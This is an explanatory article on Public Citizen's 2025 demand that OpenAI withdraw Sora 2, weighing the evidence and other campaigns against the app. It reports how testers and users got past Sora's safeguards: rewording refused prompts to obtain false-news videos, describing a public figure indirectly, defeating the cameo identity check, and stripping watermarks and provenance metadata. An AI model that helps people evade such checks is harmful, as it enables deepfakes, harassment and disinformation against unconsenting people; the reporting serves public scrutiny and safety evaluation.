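# Public Citizen's Demand that OpenAI Withdraw Sora 2, and Other Campaigns Against the App

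## What did Public Citizen demand of OpenAI?

Sora 2 was an AI model that turned a written description into a short video with matching sound. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 30 September 2025 along with a social video app called Sora. Six weeks later the US consumer group Public Citizen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand that he withdraw the model from public use. The group complained of deepfakes (realistic generated or altered footage of people or events that no camera recorded), sexualised harassment, safeguards that did not work and a danger to democracy. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. Whether the critics were right about Sora is a separate question from whether they had anything to do with its closure.

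### Sora 2 and the Sora app

OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024. The company said in its launch announcement for the second, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), that the new model followed the laws of physics more closely. A missed basketball shot now bounced off the backboard, whereas an older model might have teleported the ball into the hoop. Sora 2 could also keep a scene consistent across several shots and generate speech and sound effects in sync with the video. Clips were about ten seconds long at first, according to Maginative's *OpenAI launches Sora 2*.

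The app put the model inside a scrolling feed, where users posted their clips and remixed other people's. OpenAI itself raised concerns about doomscrolling and addiction in the announcement. It said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed, would poll users about their wellbeing, and would set default limits on how much teenagers could see in a day.

The cameo set the app apart. A user made one short recording of their face and voice to verify their identity and capture their likeness, and Sora could then put them into any scene. Users also chose who else could use their cameo. According to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025), the choices ranged from only themselves to anyone, which was the option Altman chose. They could withdraw permission later, and they could see and delete any video with their cameo in it, including other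 people's unpublished drafts. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters", as it noted in *Creating with Sora safely*.

These permissions controlled who could use a person's face. 9to5Mac reported in *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* that users initially had almost no control over what others did with their faces, and that OpenAI added limits only after things had gone wrong.

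In the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI said it would not generate public figures from text prompts and would block other real people who had not consented through a cameo. Software checked each prompt before generation, then the finished frames and a transcript of the audio. In November, the ban on public figures still covered only the living, according to CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* (2025).

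In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised to mark Sora videos in two ways so that they could be told apart from real footage. One was a visible Sora watermark, which moved around the picture in downloaded clips. The other was C2PA metadata, an industry-standard, software-readable record of a file's origin stored in the file itself. A person can crop or paint out the watermark, and can strip the metadata without changing the picture. OpenAI also kept internal search tools for tracing a clip back to Sora, and conceded in the system card that there was no single solution to provenance.

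At least one user doubted that downloaded clips carried both marks. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes running downloaded clips through two C2PA checkers. The checkers found metadata only on clips without the visible watermark, and only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download those clips. If the finding was right, most people's downloads carried only the visible watermark. But it came from one person's test of downloads from the website, and the user disclaimed any expertise.

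Access to Sora 2 widened quickly. At launch, the app was available only to iPhone users in the United States and Canada who had an invitation, and they could also use the model at sora.com. Even so, OpenAI counted more than a million downloads in under five days, according to BGR's *You Can Use OpenAI's Sora 2 On Your iPhone Right Now*. The following week, OpenAI released an API that let developers connect their own software to the model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* (2025). On 15 October, Microsoft began offering the model to developers on its own cloud platform for ten cents per second of video, as it announced in *Sora 2 now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

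On 29 October OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement for a limited time in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and brought the app to Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. The Android version arrived in all seven countries on 4 November (The Decoder, 2025). Reports from that day conflict on whether new users still needed a code. Android Authority, in *Sora is finally live on Android, and you don't need an invite* (2025), said that US users did not, while Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025), said that the app was by invitation only. By the time Public Citizen wrote, the app had expanded in five weeks from iPhones in two countries to iPhones and Android phones in seven.

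### Public Citizen and J.B. Branch

Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, according to InfluenceWatch's profile *Public Citizen*. The group describes itself as a nonprofit that champions consumers and resists corporate power, and it has claimed 500,000 members and supporters (Public Citizen, 2016). J.B. Branch, who wrote and signed the Sora letter, was its "Big Tech Accountability Advocate". He is a lawyer who previously helped build Louisiana's automated system for clearing old criminal records. In *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026), from the group's newsletter, he chose stronger enforcement as the one thing he would change about technology policy.

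The letter brought together two campaigns that Public Citizen had been running for some time, one about deepfakes and one about OpenAI.

Public Citizen's campaign against deepfakes began with elections. In May 2023 its *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation”* (2023) asked the Federal Election Commission to confirm that an existing ban covered deceptive AI-generated campaign advertisements. The group filed another petition in July. The commission decided against changing its rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). State legislatures were more receptive. Public Citizen launched a tracker of their bills in November 2023. Its *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted five states with such laws before 2024 and twenty-five after Montana passed one, which the *Tracker*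 dates to May 2025. The tally shows how closely the group had been following the subject, but it does not prove that the group caused the laws.

Public Citizen did similar work on intimate deepfakes. Its tracker listed 136 proposals across 39 states, and it offered a model law for legislators to copy. *Two-Thirds of States Enact Bills Protecting Public from Deepfake Porn* defined the target of these laws as realistic fakes showing a person nude or engaging in a sexual act. That definition excludes much of what Branch later complained about on Sora, because the women in those videos were clothed. The state laws also apply to people who make or spread a fake, whereas the Sora letter was aimed at the company supplying the tool.

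Public Citizen objected to OpenAI's corporate structure. A nonprofit board nominally controlled the profit-making company, but when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days. Robert Weissman, then Public Citizen's president, argued in his *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* that the business had prevailed over the charity meant to control it. He asked the state to investigate whether it should dissolve the nonprofit and pass its assets to other charities; Insurance Journal (2024) reported the request that January. More letters to California and Delaware followed (The Markup, 2025). In one of them, which the group summarised in *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, ‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed*, Weissman asked for at least $30 billion to go to an independent charity.

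On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI completed it despite Weissman's opposition. The Delaware Department of Justice announced the statement in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Weissman's response, *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, already cited the "rushed introduction" of Sora 2 as evidence that the company put its products ahead of safety. Branch's letter is dated thirteen days later.

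### The charges

Branch began Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025) by criticizing OpenAI's general conduct. He wrote that Sora 2 fitted a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing out products that were unsafe or lacked enough guardrails. He attributed this to a wish to be first and a habit of asking forgiveness instead of permission, which he saw in the company's nonprofit arrangements as much as in its releases. He said that whistleblowers, AI governance experts, legal scholars, the Motion Picture Association (the trade body of the big Hollywood studios) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA shared this view.

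Branch also raised likeness rights, a person's claim to control the use of their name, image and voice. He wrote that Sora's guardrails had failed to stop deepfakes of living people who never agreed to appear, such as the actor Bryan Cranston. OpenAI called its system opt-in, meaning that nobody may use a person's likeness without their consent, but Branch cited research that found people could easily get around it. He also objected to mass-produced videos of dead celebrities, including Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. He said OpenAI had paused such videos only temporarily, and only when estates complained.

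The next charge was harassment. OpenAI blocked nudity, but users were putting real women into fetish videos without it, involving pregnancy, swelling bodies, giantesses, and people swallowing one another whole. Although these women had opted in to the cameo feature, Branch called the result a "nonconsensual imagery problem", which makes sense only if agreeing to appear in strangers' videos is different from agreeing to appear in these. He added that women were most affected by such content. He also pointed to videos of young men, "potentially minors", with a popular porn star, and to adults making videos of pre-teen girls. He called this grey-area content that moderators should have caught, but did not allege that it was child sexual abuse material.

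Branch described a "total failure" of technical protections, beginning with copyright. OpenAI had launched with an opt-out policy that let users borrow a character until its owner objected, so clips of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking methamphetamine had spread. He called the safeguards "non-existent in practice". Researchers had bypassed the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of launch, and free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes. He concluded that the provenance controls were useless and that clever prompting could defeat the content filters.

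Branch used his strongest language about the harm to shared evidence, calling Sora 2 a "direct and existential threat" to the information people hold in common. He argued that effortless realistic fakes erode people's trust in video itself, and that an addictive, endlessly scrolling feed makes the damage worse. He compared the experience to "sugary cereal for the brain". With the November 2026 midterm elections a year away, he cited a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which Sora 2 produced convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 false claims. He granted that Sora made "fun" videos with some social utility, but thought this benefit was small compared with the harm.

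This last charge seems to have mattered most to the group. Public Citizen put it first in the press release accompanying the letter. In an Associated Press interview for *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025), Branch called the threat to democracy "our biggest concern" and said that people remember the first video released. If so, even a sound correction would do little good afterward.

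### Withdrawal, suspension or pause

Branch asked OpenAI to remove Sora 2 from "all public-facing platforms, including" the iPhone app, the Android app, sora.com and access through Microsoft's Azure. He did not name OpenAI's own developer API, which had been open for a month, but the word "including" suggests that he was giving examples and that the demand covered the API too. Closing the app would not by itself have met the demand. OpenAI kept the API running until 24 September 2026, according to its developer page *Sora 2*, five months after the app closed.

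Branch used three different terms for how long the model should be unavailable. In the subject line and opening paragraph he demanded an immediate "withdrawal", and he closed by asking Altman to confirm one. In the heading above his final demands he called for an "immediate, indefinite suspension" of public access. Under that heading, he urged OpenAI to "pause this deployment" while it worked with legal experts, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates on firm technological and ethical limits.

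A withdrawal, an indefinite suspension and a pause would each have taken Sora 2 offline at once, but they differ on whether it could return. A withdrawal implies that it would not. An indefinite suspension allows a return but sets no date, and a pause implies that the product will come back when some piece of work is finished. The most sensible reading of the whole letter is that Sora 2 should be removed indefinitely but could return if conditions were met, since Branch also asked for a process that would provide "guarantees" against profound social risks "before any public release", which implies that a release could happen.

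If OpenAI had to guarantee safety before ending its pause, the pause might never end. Branch did not say what would count as a guarantee or who would judge it, and OpenAI had already admitted in its system card that some harmful behaviour might get past its safeguards.

Public Citizen's demand was inconsistent, and reporters described the same letter differently. Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that the group was demanding that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 from the public, which matches the letter's subject line and opening. CyberScoop wrote that the group wanted the tool taken offline temporarily, and quoted the sentence about a pause. Neither outlet misquoted the group on what it wanted, but each reported only half of the demand. The press release may explain the difference. Its headline uses the word "withdraw", but the only passage it quotes on what OpenAI should do is the one containing the pause.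 CyberScoop also quoted a line about "underage individuals depicted in sexual contexts" that appears in the release and not in the letter, so its reporter probably worked at least partly from the release.

The letter is dated Monday 10 November 2025, though both outlets dated it to the next day. Branch sent copies to the House and Senate oversight committees and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, but he did not ask them to do anything in the letter. He cited no statute that OpenAI had broken and set no deadline beyond a "prompt response", so the copies were the closest the letter came to a threat.

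OpenAI had already made concessions to some of its critics, announcing agreements in October with King's family and with Cranston. "That's all well and good if you're famous," Branch told Ortutay and O'Brien. He said that the company released first, apologised afterwards, and responded to the outrage of "a very small population" while neglecting "the plight of everyday users". A woman who found her face in a stranger's fetish video had no estate or talent agency to negotiate for her. Branch thought OpenAI could have addressed many of these problems through design choices before release.

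## How well does the evidence support the letter?

Branch's letter has eighteen footnotes, most of them to news stories from October 2025. None cites a test by Public Citizen, so the letter is only as reliable as the reporting it cites. That reporting supports most of what Branch said people could do with Sora 2, but it gives much less evidence of how often they did it.

### False news

Branch's warning about the midterms rested on a single test. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported that two NewsGuard analysts took 20 false claims from its database, all of which had spread online in the previous three weeks. They typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement and tried up to two rewordings if Sora refused. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20, including all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying pro-Russian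 ballots, and another showed US immigration officers detaining a toddler.

Sora produced videos for 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt. It refused the other nine at first, then produced videos for five of them after a rewording and still refused four. So the headline figure of 80% (16 of 20) applies to a persistent user, and 55% is fairer for someone who asks only once.

The sample of 20 claims was also small. If it had been a random sample of false news, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true rate in 95 of 100 such samples) would run from about 58% to 92%. It was not random, because the analysts took the most recent claims and left out six that centred on named public officials, since OpenAI said it blocked public figures. If they had kept those six and Sora had refused them all, the rate would have been 16 in 26, or 62%.

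These percentages measure how often the model complied, not whether the videos deceived viewers. NewsGuard's own analysts judged the videos convincing, though they noted some mismatched lip movements and abrupt changes between frames. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, did not dispute the findings. He told NewsGuard that the company's rules prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it took action when it detected misuse.

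There is some evidence that Sora videos fooled people. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three that circulated as footage of police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters. The clips drew millions of views, and many users seemed to believe them despite the watermark. Better evidence came a month after the letter, in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. The Times examined comments from more than 3,000 users on a fake television interview about selling food stamps for cash, and found that nearly two-thirds responded as if it were real. Its reporters used AI tools to help sort the comments, and people who comment are not a representative sample of viewers. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Even so, its analysis showed how people reacted to a Sora video they came across online, which NewsGuard's test could not show.

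Under controlled conditions, people distinguish real video from AI video a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults 18 short clips each, half of them real and half from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. The clips were silent everyday scenes, and participants knew they were looking for fakes, so the figure may not carry over to a false news report in a busy feed. Participants also mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI, which fits Branch's wider fear that people will stop trusting genuine footage. But there is no earlier measurement to compare this with, so it doesn't show that Sora caused the distrust.

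A viewer who doubts a video might ask a chatbot, but chatbots are a poor check. In a second NewsGuard study, *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) took 20 Sora videos of false claims without their watermarks and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. xAI's Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers (95%), OpenAI's own ChatGPT in 37 (92.5%) and Google's Gemini in 31 (78%). The study counted refusals to answer as misses. The two questions about each video are also not independent, so the effective sample is closer to 20 than 40. Felix acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot tell whether content is AI-generated, but its answers mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests.

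With the watermark left on, Gemini missed no videos, ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. In one answer, Grok mistook the watermark for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News". The visible watermark evidently helped detection a good deal until it was removed.

### Impersonation, watermarks and filters

Testers at the company Reality Defender got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours and succeeded with every person they tried to impersonate, according to the TIME article *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025). OpenAI replied that the testers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to defeat its protections, which it said it was continually strengthening. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools.

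Ostrovsky's article does not settle the disagreement, which matters because the skill required determines how many people could bypass the safeguards. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection and so gains from public alarm, but OpenAI disputed only how hard the breach was, not that it happened. Branch weakened his use of the test by counting it twice. He cited Ostrovsky once for "further research" showing that the opt-in system was unreliable, and again a page later for researchers bypassing the safeguards within a day, so a reader could easily take these for two findings.

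The watermark was weaker still. NewsGuard and the technology site 404 Media both found that anyone could remove it quickly and for free. Felix did not answer NewsGuard's question about this. In 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, said it was predictable that people would remove the watermark. Neither he nor Rachel Tobac, a security executive also interviewed for the article, thought this was a reason to stop using watermarks, which Tobac called the "bare minimum".

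OpenAI's other mark, the C2PA metadata, failed largely because of other companies. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora clip to eight platforms, all of which stripped out the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to see. OpenAI could not make Facebook or TikTok preserve its labels, but it was responsible for a gap that the Post mentioned in passing. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the metadata. Branch missed this, though it would have been one of his better arguments for including developer access in the demand.

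Branch went furthest beyond his evidence when he called the safeguards "non-existent in practice". Within eight days of launch, users were complaining that they could hardly generate anything without hitting a violation error, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. The copyright free-for-all that Branch described happened mainly in that first week. Public Citizen's press release was less careful than the letter on this point, alleging a "lack of any technical protections for copyright holders".

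The best comparison with other products also counts against him. In *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that monitors antisemitism, reported giving four generators the same 50 hateful or extremist prompts. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's model two, and the original Sora none. The League had shown OpenAI several of the prompts after earlier testing, which may have raised Sora 2's score. He could accurately have called Sora 2 leaky, which would have been damaging enough, because a model that accepts 20 of 50 such prompts is hardly safe. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, a report by the campaign group Ekō, also pressed the point that the model is unsafe.

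### Harassment and minors

Branch's only source for the fetish videos was a Business Insider article by Katie Notopoulos. He cited it for the videos of women, the claim that these made the app hostile, and the videos involving young people. One journalist's report can establish that Sora produced such material, but Branch also called the problem "severe" and gave no number of videos, victims or complaints to support that.

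He described a real gap in how companies moderate sexual content. Nudity filters look for exposed bodies and sexual acts, but a fetish video may contain neither. A clothed woman who is heavily pregnant, or as tall as a building, could appear in an advertisement or a children's film, so a frame-by-frame check will not flag her. The clip is sexual because of the interest of the person who requested it and harassment because the woman never agreed to be shown that way, and neither fact is visible in the picture. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's system card promised to block "racy output" of real people as well as nudity, but much of this material would not look racy to anyone outside its audience.

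OpenAI responded to CyberScoop by pointing to the cameo permissions. The right to delete a video helps a woman only after she has found it, and deleting it from Sora does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI later came closer to a remedy with an optional stricter setting, described in its safety guide, that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. This would cover several of the fetishes on Branch's list if the user knew to turn it on.

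Just before Branch sent his letter, 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* described an account on X that had posted dozens of AI-generated strangulation videos since mid-October, most of them showing a "teenage girl". OpenAI already prohibited such violence, so dozens of clips on one account are good evidence that a filter failed, but they are weak evidence that such videos were flooding social media. Branch did not cite the report, but an Associated Press story about his letter, carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, mentioned it.

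Branch cited a survey by the National Organization for Women (NOW) and the data-removal company Incogni as evidence that women suffer most from such content. The survey, reported in NOW's *One in Four American Women Face Online Harassment*, covered only women, so it cannot show that they fare worse than men. It also came out six months before Sora 2. The claim is probably right, though, as CyberScoop described non-consensual pornography targeting women as by far the most popular use of deepfakes in the generative AI era.

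Public Citizen's letter and press release, issued on the same day, made different accusations about minors. In the letter, Branch was unsure whether the young men shown with a porn star were minors, and he did not say that the videos of pre-teen girls were sexual. The press release dropped these qualifications and referred to "underage individuals depicted in sexual contexts", a much more serious charge that nothing in the letter supports. TechStory has described spoof toy advertisements that put AI-generated children together with sex toys, but its account is second-hand, attributes the advertisements to Sora along with other tools, and does not support what Public Citizen wrote in November.

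### The footnotes

Two of Branch's citations point to the wrong source. He credited 404 Media with the figure of under four minutes for removing the watermark, but 404 Media wrote "a few minutes" in one sentence and "a matter of seconds" in another. NewsGuard recorded "approximately four minutes", with one tool. The error probably came from The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*, which summarised NewsGuard's test and changed "approximately" to "under". Branch's wording is almost identical to The Decoder's. It matches again where he says that Sora made "convincing, news-style videos" for 16 claims, although NewsGuard had said that most of the videos, but not all, looked like news broadcasts.

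The other error is in the citation for the Motion Picture Association's view that OpenAI, not rights holders, is responsible for preventing infringement. Branch's note refers back to footnote 4, a CNBC story about Bryan Cranston, but the Variety story about the association is in footnote 3.

Neither error weakens the argument. 404 Media removed the watermark even faster than Branch said, and the correct source for the studios' position is listed one line above the wrong one.

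His opening claim, that critics from whistleblowers to Hollywood studios had "universally criticized" OpenAI's conduct, has a more serious problem, because three of its sources predate Sora 2. The source for the whistleblowers dates from June 2024. Those for the governance experts and the legal scholars date from August 2025, a day apart, and appear to concern the same open letter about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The three sources are fair evidence of a long-running complaint about the company, but only the studios and the actors' union were objecting to Sora 2.

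### From documented harm to withdrawal

Even if every charge were accurate, it would not follow that OpenAI should take the model offline. Branch reached that conclusion by judging that the risks "far outweigh" the fun, but he measured neither. He also needed to show that OpenAI could not fix Sora 2 while people kept using it, and the evidence on this is mixed. NewsGuard's analysts once obtained a lookalike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by describing him indirectly, but within a week the same request failed on several accounts. OpenAI could evidently close gaps, but, as Branch complained, it tended to do so after others had found them.

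A bigger difficulty is that withdrawing Sora 2 would leave its rivals available. OpenAI told the Times that its app was one of dozens of similar tools, many without any safeguards. A former OpenAI engineer quoted by Michigan Public (2025) defended the release by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. Farid, who has no stake in the company, also said that Sora 2 was not uniquely dangerous and that a model without its protections would eventually appear. Rival tools could already produce deceptive clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) tested clips from three other generators, and viewers recognised only 43% of those made from a text description as AI-generated. If the League's figures are any guide, a user who switched from Sora 2 to Veo 3 would have had fewer requests refused.

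The best reply is that Sora 2 was more than a video generator, because OpenAI released it in a free app with a feed and a library of real people's faces. The Decoder argued that the app's reach put most of the responsibility on OpenAI. Without the app, a Russian influence operation will find another tool, but a bored user who makes a humiliating video of a stranger because the app makes it easy may not bother.

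The events after OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026 do not settle which of these views is right. According to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026), weekly users of the Chinese app Kling rose 4% the following week, to 2.6 million. Kling therefore gained about 100,000 users, when Sora had 4.7 million a month. But Sora was still running that week, and Kling was already the larger app, with 7.8 million monthly users. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance then added its own video model to its editing app CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users. Sora's reach was no longer exceptional, at least by the spring of 2026.

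The other objection is that withdrawal would remove lawful expression along with the abuse. In UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), the law student Tej Munshi explains that the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. Some scholars extend this to deepfakes. Ostrovsky reported that a federal judge had that August struck down a California law against election deepfakes, after Elon Musk's company X challenged it on free speech grounds. People may lawfully make parody, satire and invented scenes with historical figures, and most Sora users had done nothing wrong.

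The First Amendment argument does not apply to Public Citizen's demand, because the amendment restrains the government and Branch was writing to a private company, which may stop offering a product whenever it likes. Withdrawal could still take away a means of expression. Satirists could use another generator, but Branch's side cannot rely too heavily on that answer, because the more easily other tools can replace Sora 2, the less its withdrawal would limit either expression or harm.

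The evidence strongly supported ending strangers' access to cameos, at least until OpenAI could control what they did with them, and marking the clips that developers made. It gave weaker support for removing the whole model, because only some of the harms depended on features particular to Sora. The harassment relied on the cameo library and on a setting that let anyone use a person's face. Satire needs neither, and false news reports needed only a video generator, of which there were many.

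## Who else objected to Sora 2, and what did they obtain?

Most of Sora's other critics asked for much less than Public Citizen did. Studios wanted control of their characters, while actors and bereaved families wanted control of faces and voices. OpenAI gave them much of this within weeks. Groups that spoke for teenagers and the general public have obtained far less.

### Studios and publishers

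Mediaweek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a studio could not file one objection to cover all its work under the opt-out rule at launch. Owners therefore had to notice what strangers were making and then complain about it.

Altman changed course in *Sora update #1*, promising owners control over characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid their use. He also offered a share of revenue to owners who allowed it, and warned that some videos would still get through. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates the post to Friday 3 October, three days after launch.

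The Hollywood studios complained publicly after that, in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), dated 6 October. The association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, noted that OpenAI had promised more control "soon" and said this was not enough. He said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job and that the company had to acknowledge this and act immediately. The concession came three days earlier, so his statement can't have caused it. Private complaints may have, since Altman wrote that he was hearing from many rights holders, although he described them as "very excited" about a new kind of fan fiction. Altman did not concede Rivkin's point about responsibility.

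404 Media found that Sora's filters soon blocked even characters in the public domain, such as Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, as well as a request for Dracula in Paris. Users could therefore no longer make some lawful videos. The quick change also supports Branch's case, because if OpenAI could block this much in about a week, it could presumably have done so before release.

The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), a Japanese trade body whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. CODA (2025) asked OpenAI not to train Sora 2 on its members' work without permission, and to respond sincerely when members complained about particular videos. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand, so offering to stop when asked does not excuse the earlier use. Mateo reported for Anime News Network that eighteen companies,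 including the publisher Kodansha and the games company Square Enix, made similar complaints in a joint statement.

CODA inferred that OpenAI had trained Sora on Japanese works because much of its output closely resembled them. That is reasonable, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a particular character that wasn't in its training data. But the resemblance doesn't show which copies OpenAI used or that using them was illegal, and CODA said only that the copying "may" infringe copyright.

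OpenAI replied in early November. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, it said it had set guardrails to stop users generating well-known characters without the owners' consent, and was talking directly to studios and rights holders. They reported no promise about training. The request about training would be far more expensive to meet than the one about characters. OpenAI can block a character by filtering prompts and outputs, but to remove a studio's films from the training data, it would have to retrain the model without them.

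### The King estate and other families

OpenAI's ban on public figures did not cover the dead. Users made video of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a grocery store and fleeing the police, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Another clip showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, and his estate complained to OpenAI.

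On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of him while the company strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) noted that this wording implied the videos might return. OpenAI also said that other estates could ask it to exclude their relatives. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* (2025), it had apparently offered this before, but only for the "recently deceased". King died in 1968, so the October announcement seems to have widened the offer.

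The policy was still opt-out. OpenAI said in the joint statement that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control", but families had to ask for it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would distinguish a public figure from a historical one, or whether every family would have to apply separately. Altman had promised the owners of characters such as SpongeBob something close to opt-in, which on paper was better protection than most dead public figures had.

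After Cranston's complaint, Sora still generally permitted videos of celebrities as long as they were dead, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review. NPR listed Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X among the people whom users had been able to depict. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI had also cracked down on videos of Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers, again only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union.

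In its defense, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Bernice King replied that many of the clips of her father "never rose to the level of free speech" and were just foolishness. She's right about the clips, and I think most viewers would agree, but a veto that let families block racist jokes would also let them block accurate but unflattering reconstructions. A politician's heirs would have good reason to use it that way.

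California gives heirs the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, but other states offer families less protection, according to NPR. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that a company might therefore face "little legal downside" in waiting for someone to complain.

### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

Cranston's case was different because OpenAI had broken its own opt-in rule. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. Two big Hollywood talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had already opted their clients out of Sora the week before the King announcement, and United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

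The dispute ended on 20 October with a joint statement from OpenAI, Cranston, the union, both agencies and the agents' trade association. In the version SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who do not opt in. OpenAI also promised to deal with complaints quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. The union's president, Sean Astin, called this "a positive resolution" in TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* and welcomed OpenAI's commitment to an opt-in system.

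OpenAI had been committed to that system since launch. Cranston obtained a promise to enforce it better, but the signatories did not explain what had changed or offer a way to test whether it worked.

They also jointly backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would ban unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. NPR (2025) reported that California law already required performers' consent for digital replicas. Supporting a bill requires little of a company until Congress passes it, but the bill was the only part of the settlement that could have given people without an agent a new legal right.

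### Teenagers

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates films, games and technology for families, published assessments of two OpenAI products on 23 October. It rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers and Sora an "Unacceptable Risk", and recommended that teenagers not use Sora (Common Sense Media, 2025). ChatGPT's parental controls could alert a parent to signs of self-harm, though often more than a day late. On Sora, parents could switch off only the personalised feed, continuous scrolling and direct messages. They could not see what their child was making or who had access to the child's cameo.

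The assessors were especially worried that teenagers who shared a cameo with friends, such as classmates, could be put into humiliating scenes they had never agreed to. OpenAI had tried to stop people downloading videos of others' cameos, but the assessors found these measures easy to bypass, so the clips could spread outside the app. They also found that Sora would treat suicidal thoughts and eating disorders in a cheerful, playful style without offering any crisis resources. Their announcement gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur.

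OpenAI said in its safety guide that it filtered the feed for teen accounts, did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and prevented adults from starting conversations with them. These protections may keep adult strangers away, but they do little about classmates. In November, Good Morning America reported the worries about teenagers alongside OpenAI's general assurances about consent and deletion, which do not answer the complaint about parental controls.

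Ekō's researchers tested the teen protections more directly by opening four new accounts, registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, and entering simple prompts, according to Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. On 21 November Ekō reported that the accounts had produced 22 harmful videos, including school-shooter roleplay and a young girl snorting the painkiller Percocet. Some prompts about violence produced videos of armed or aggressive Black boys, although the researchers had not mentioned race.

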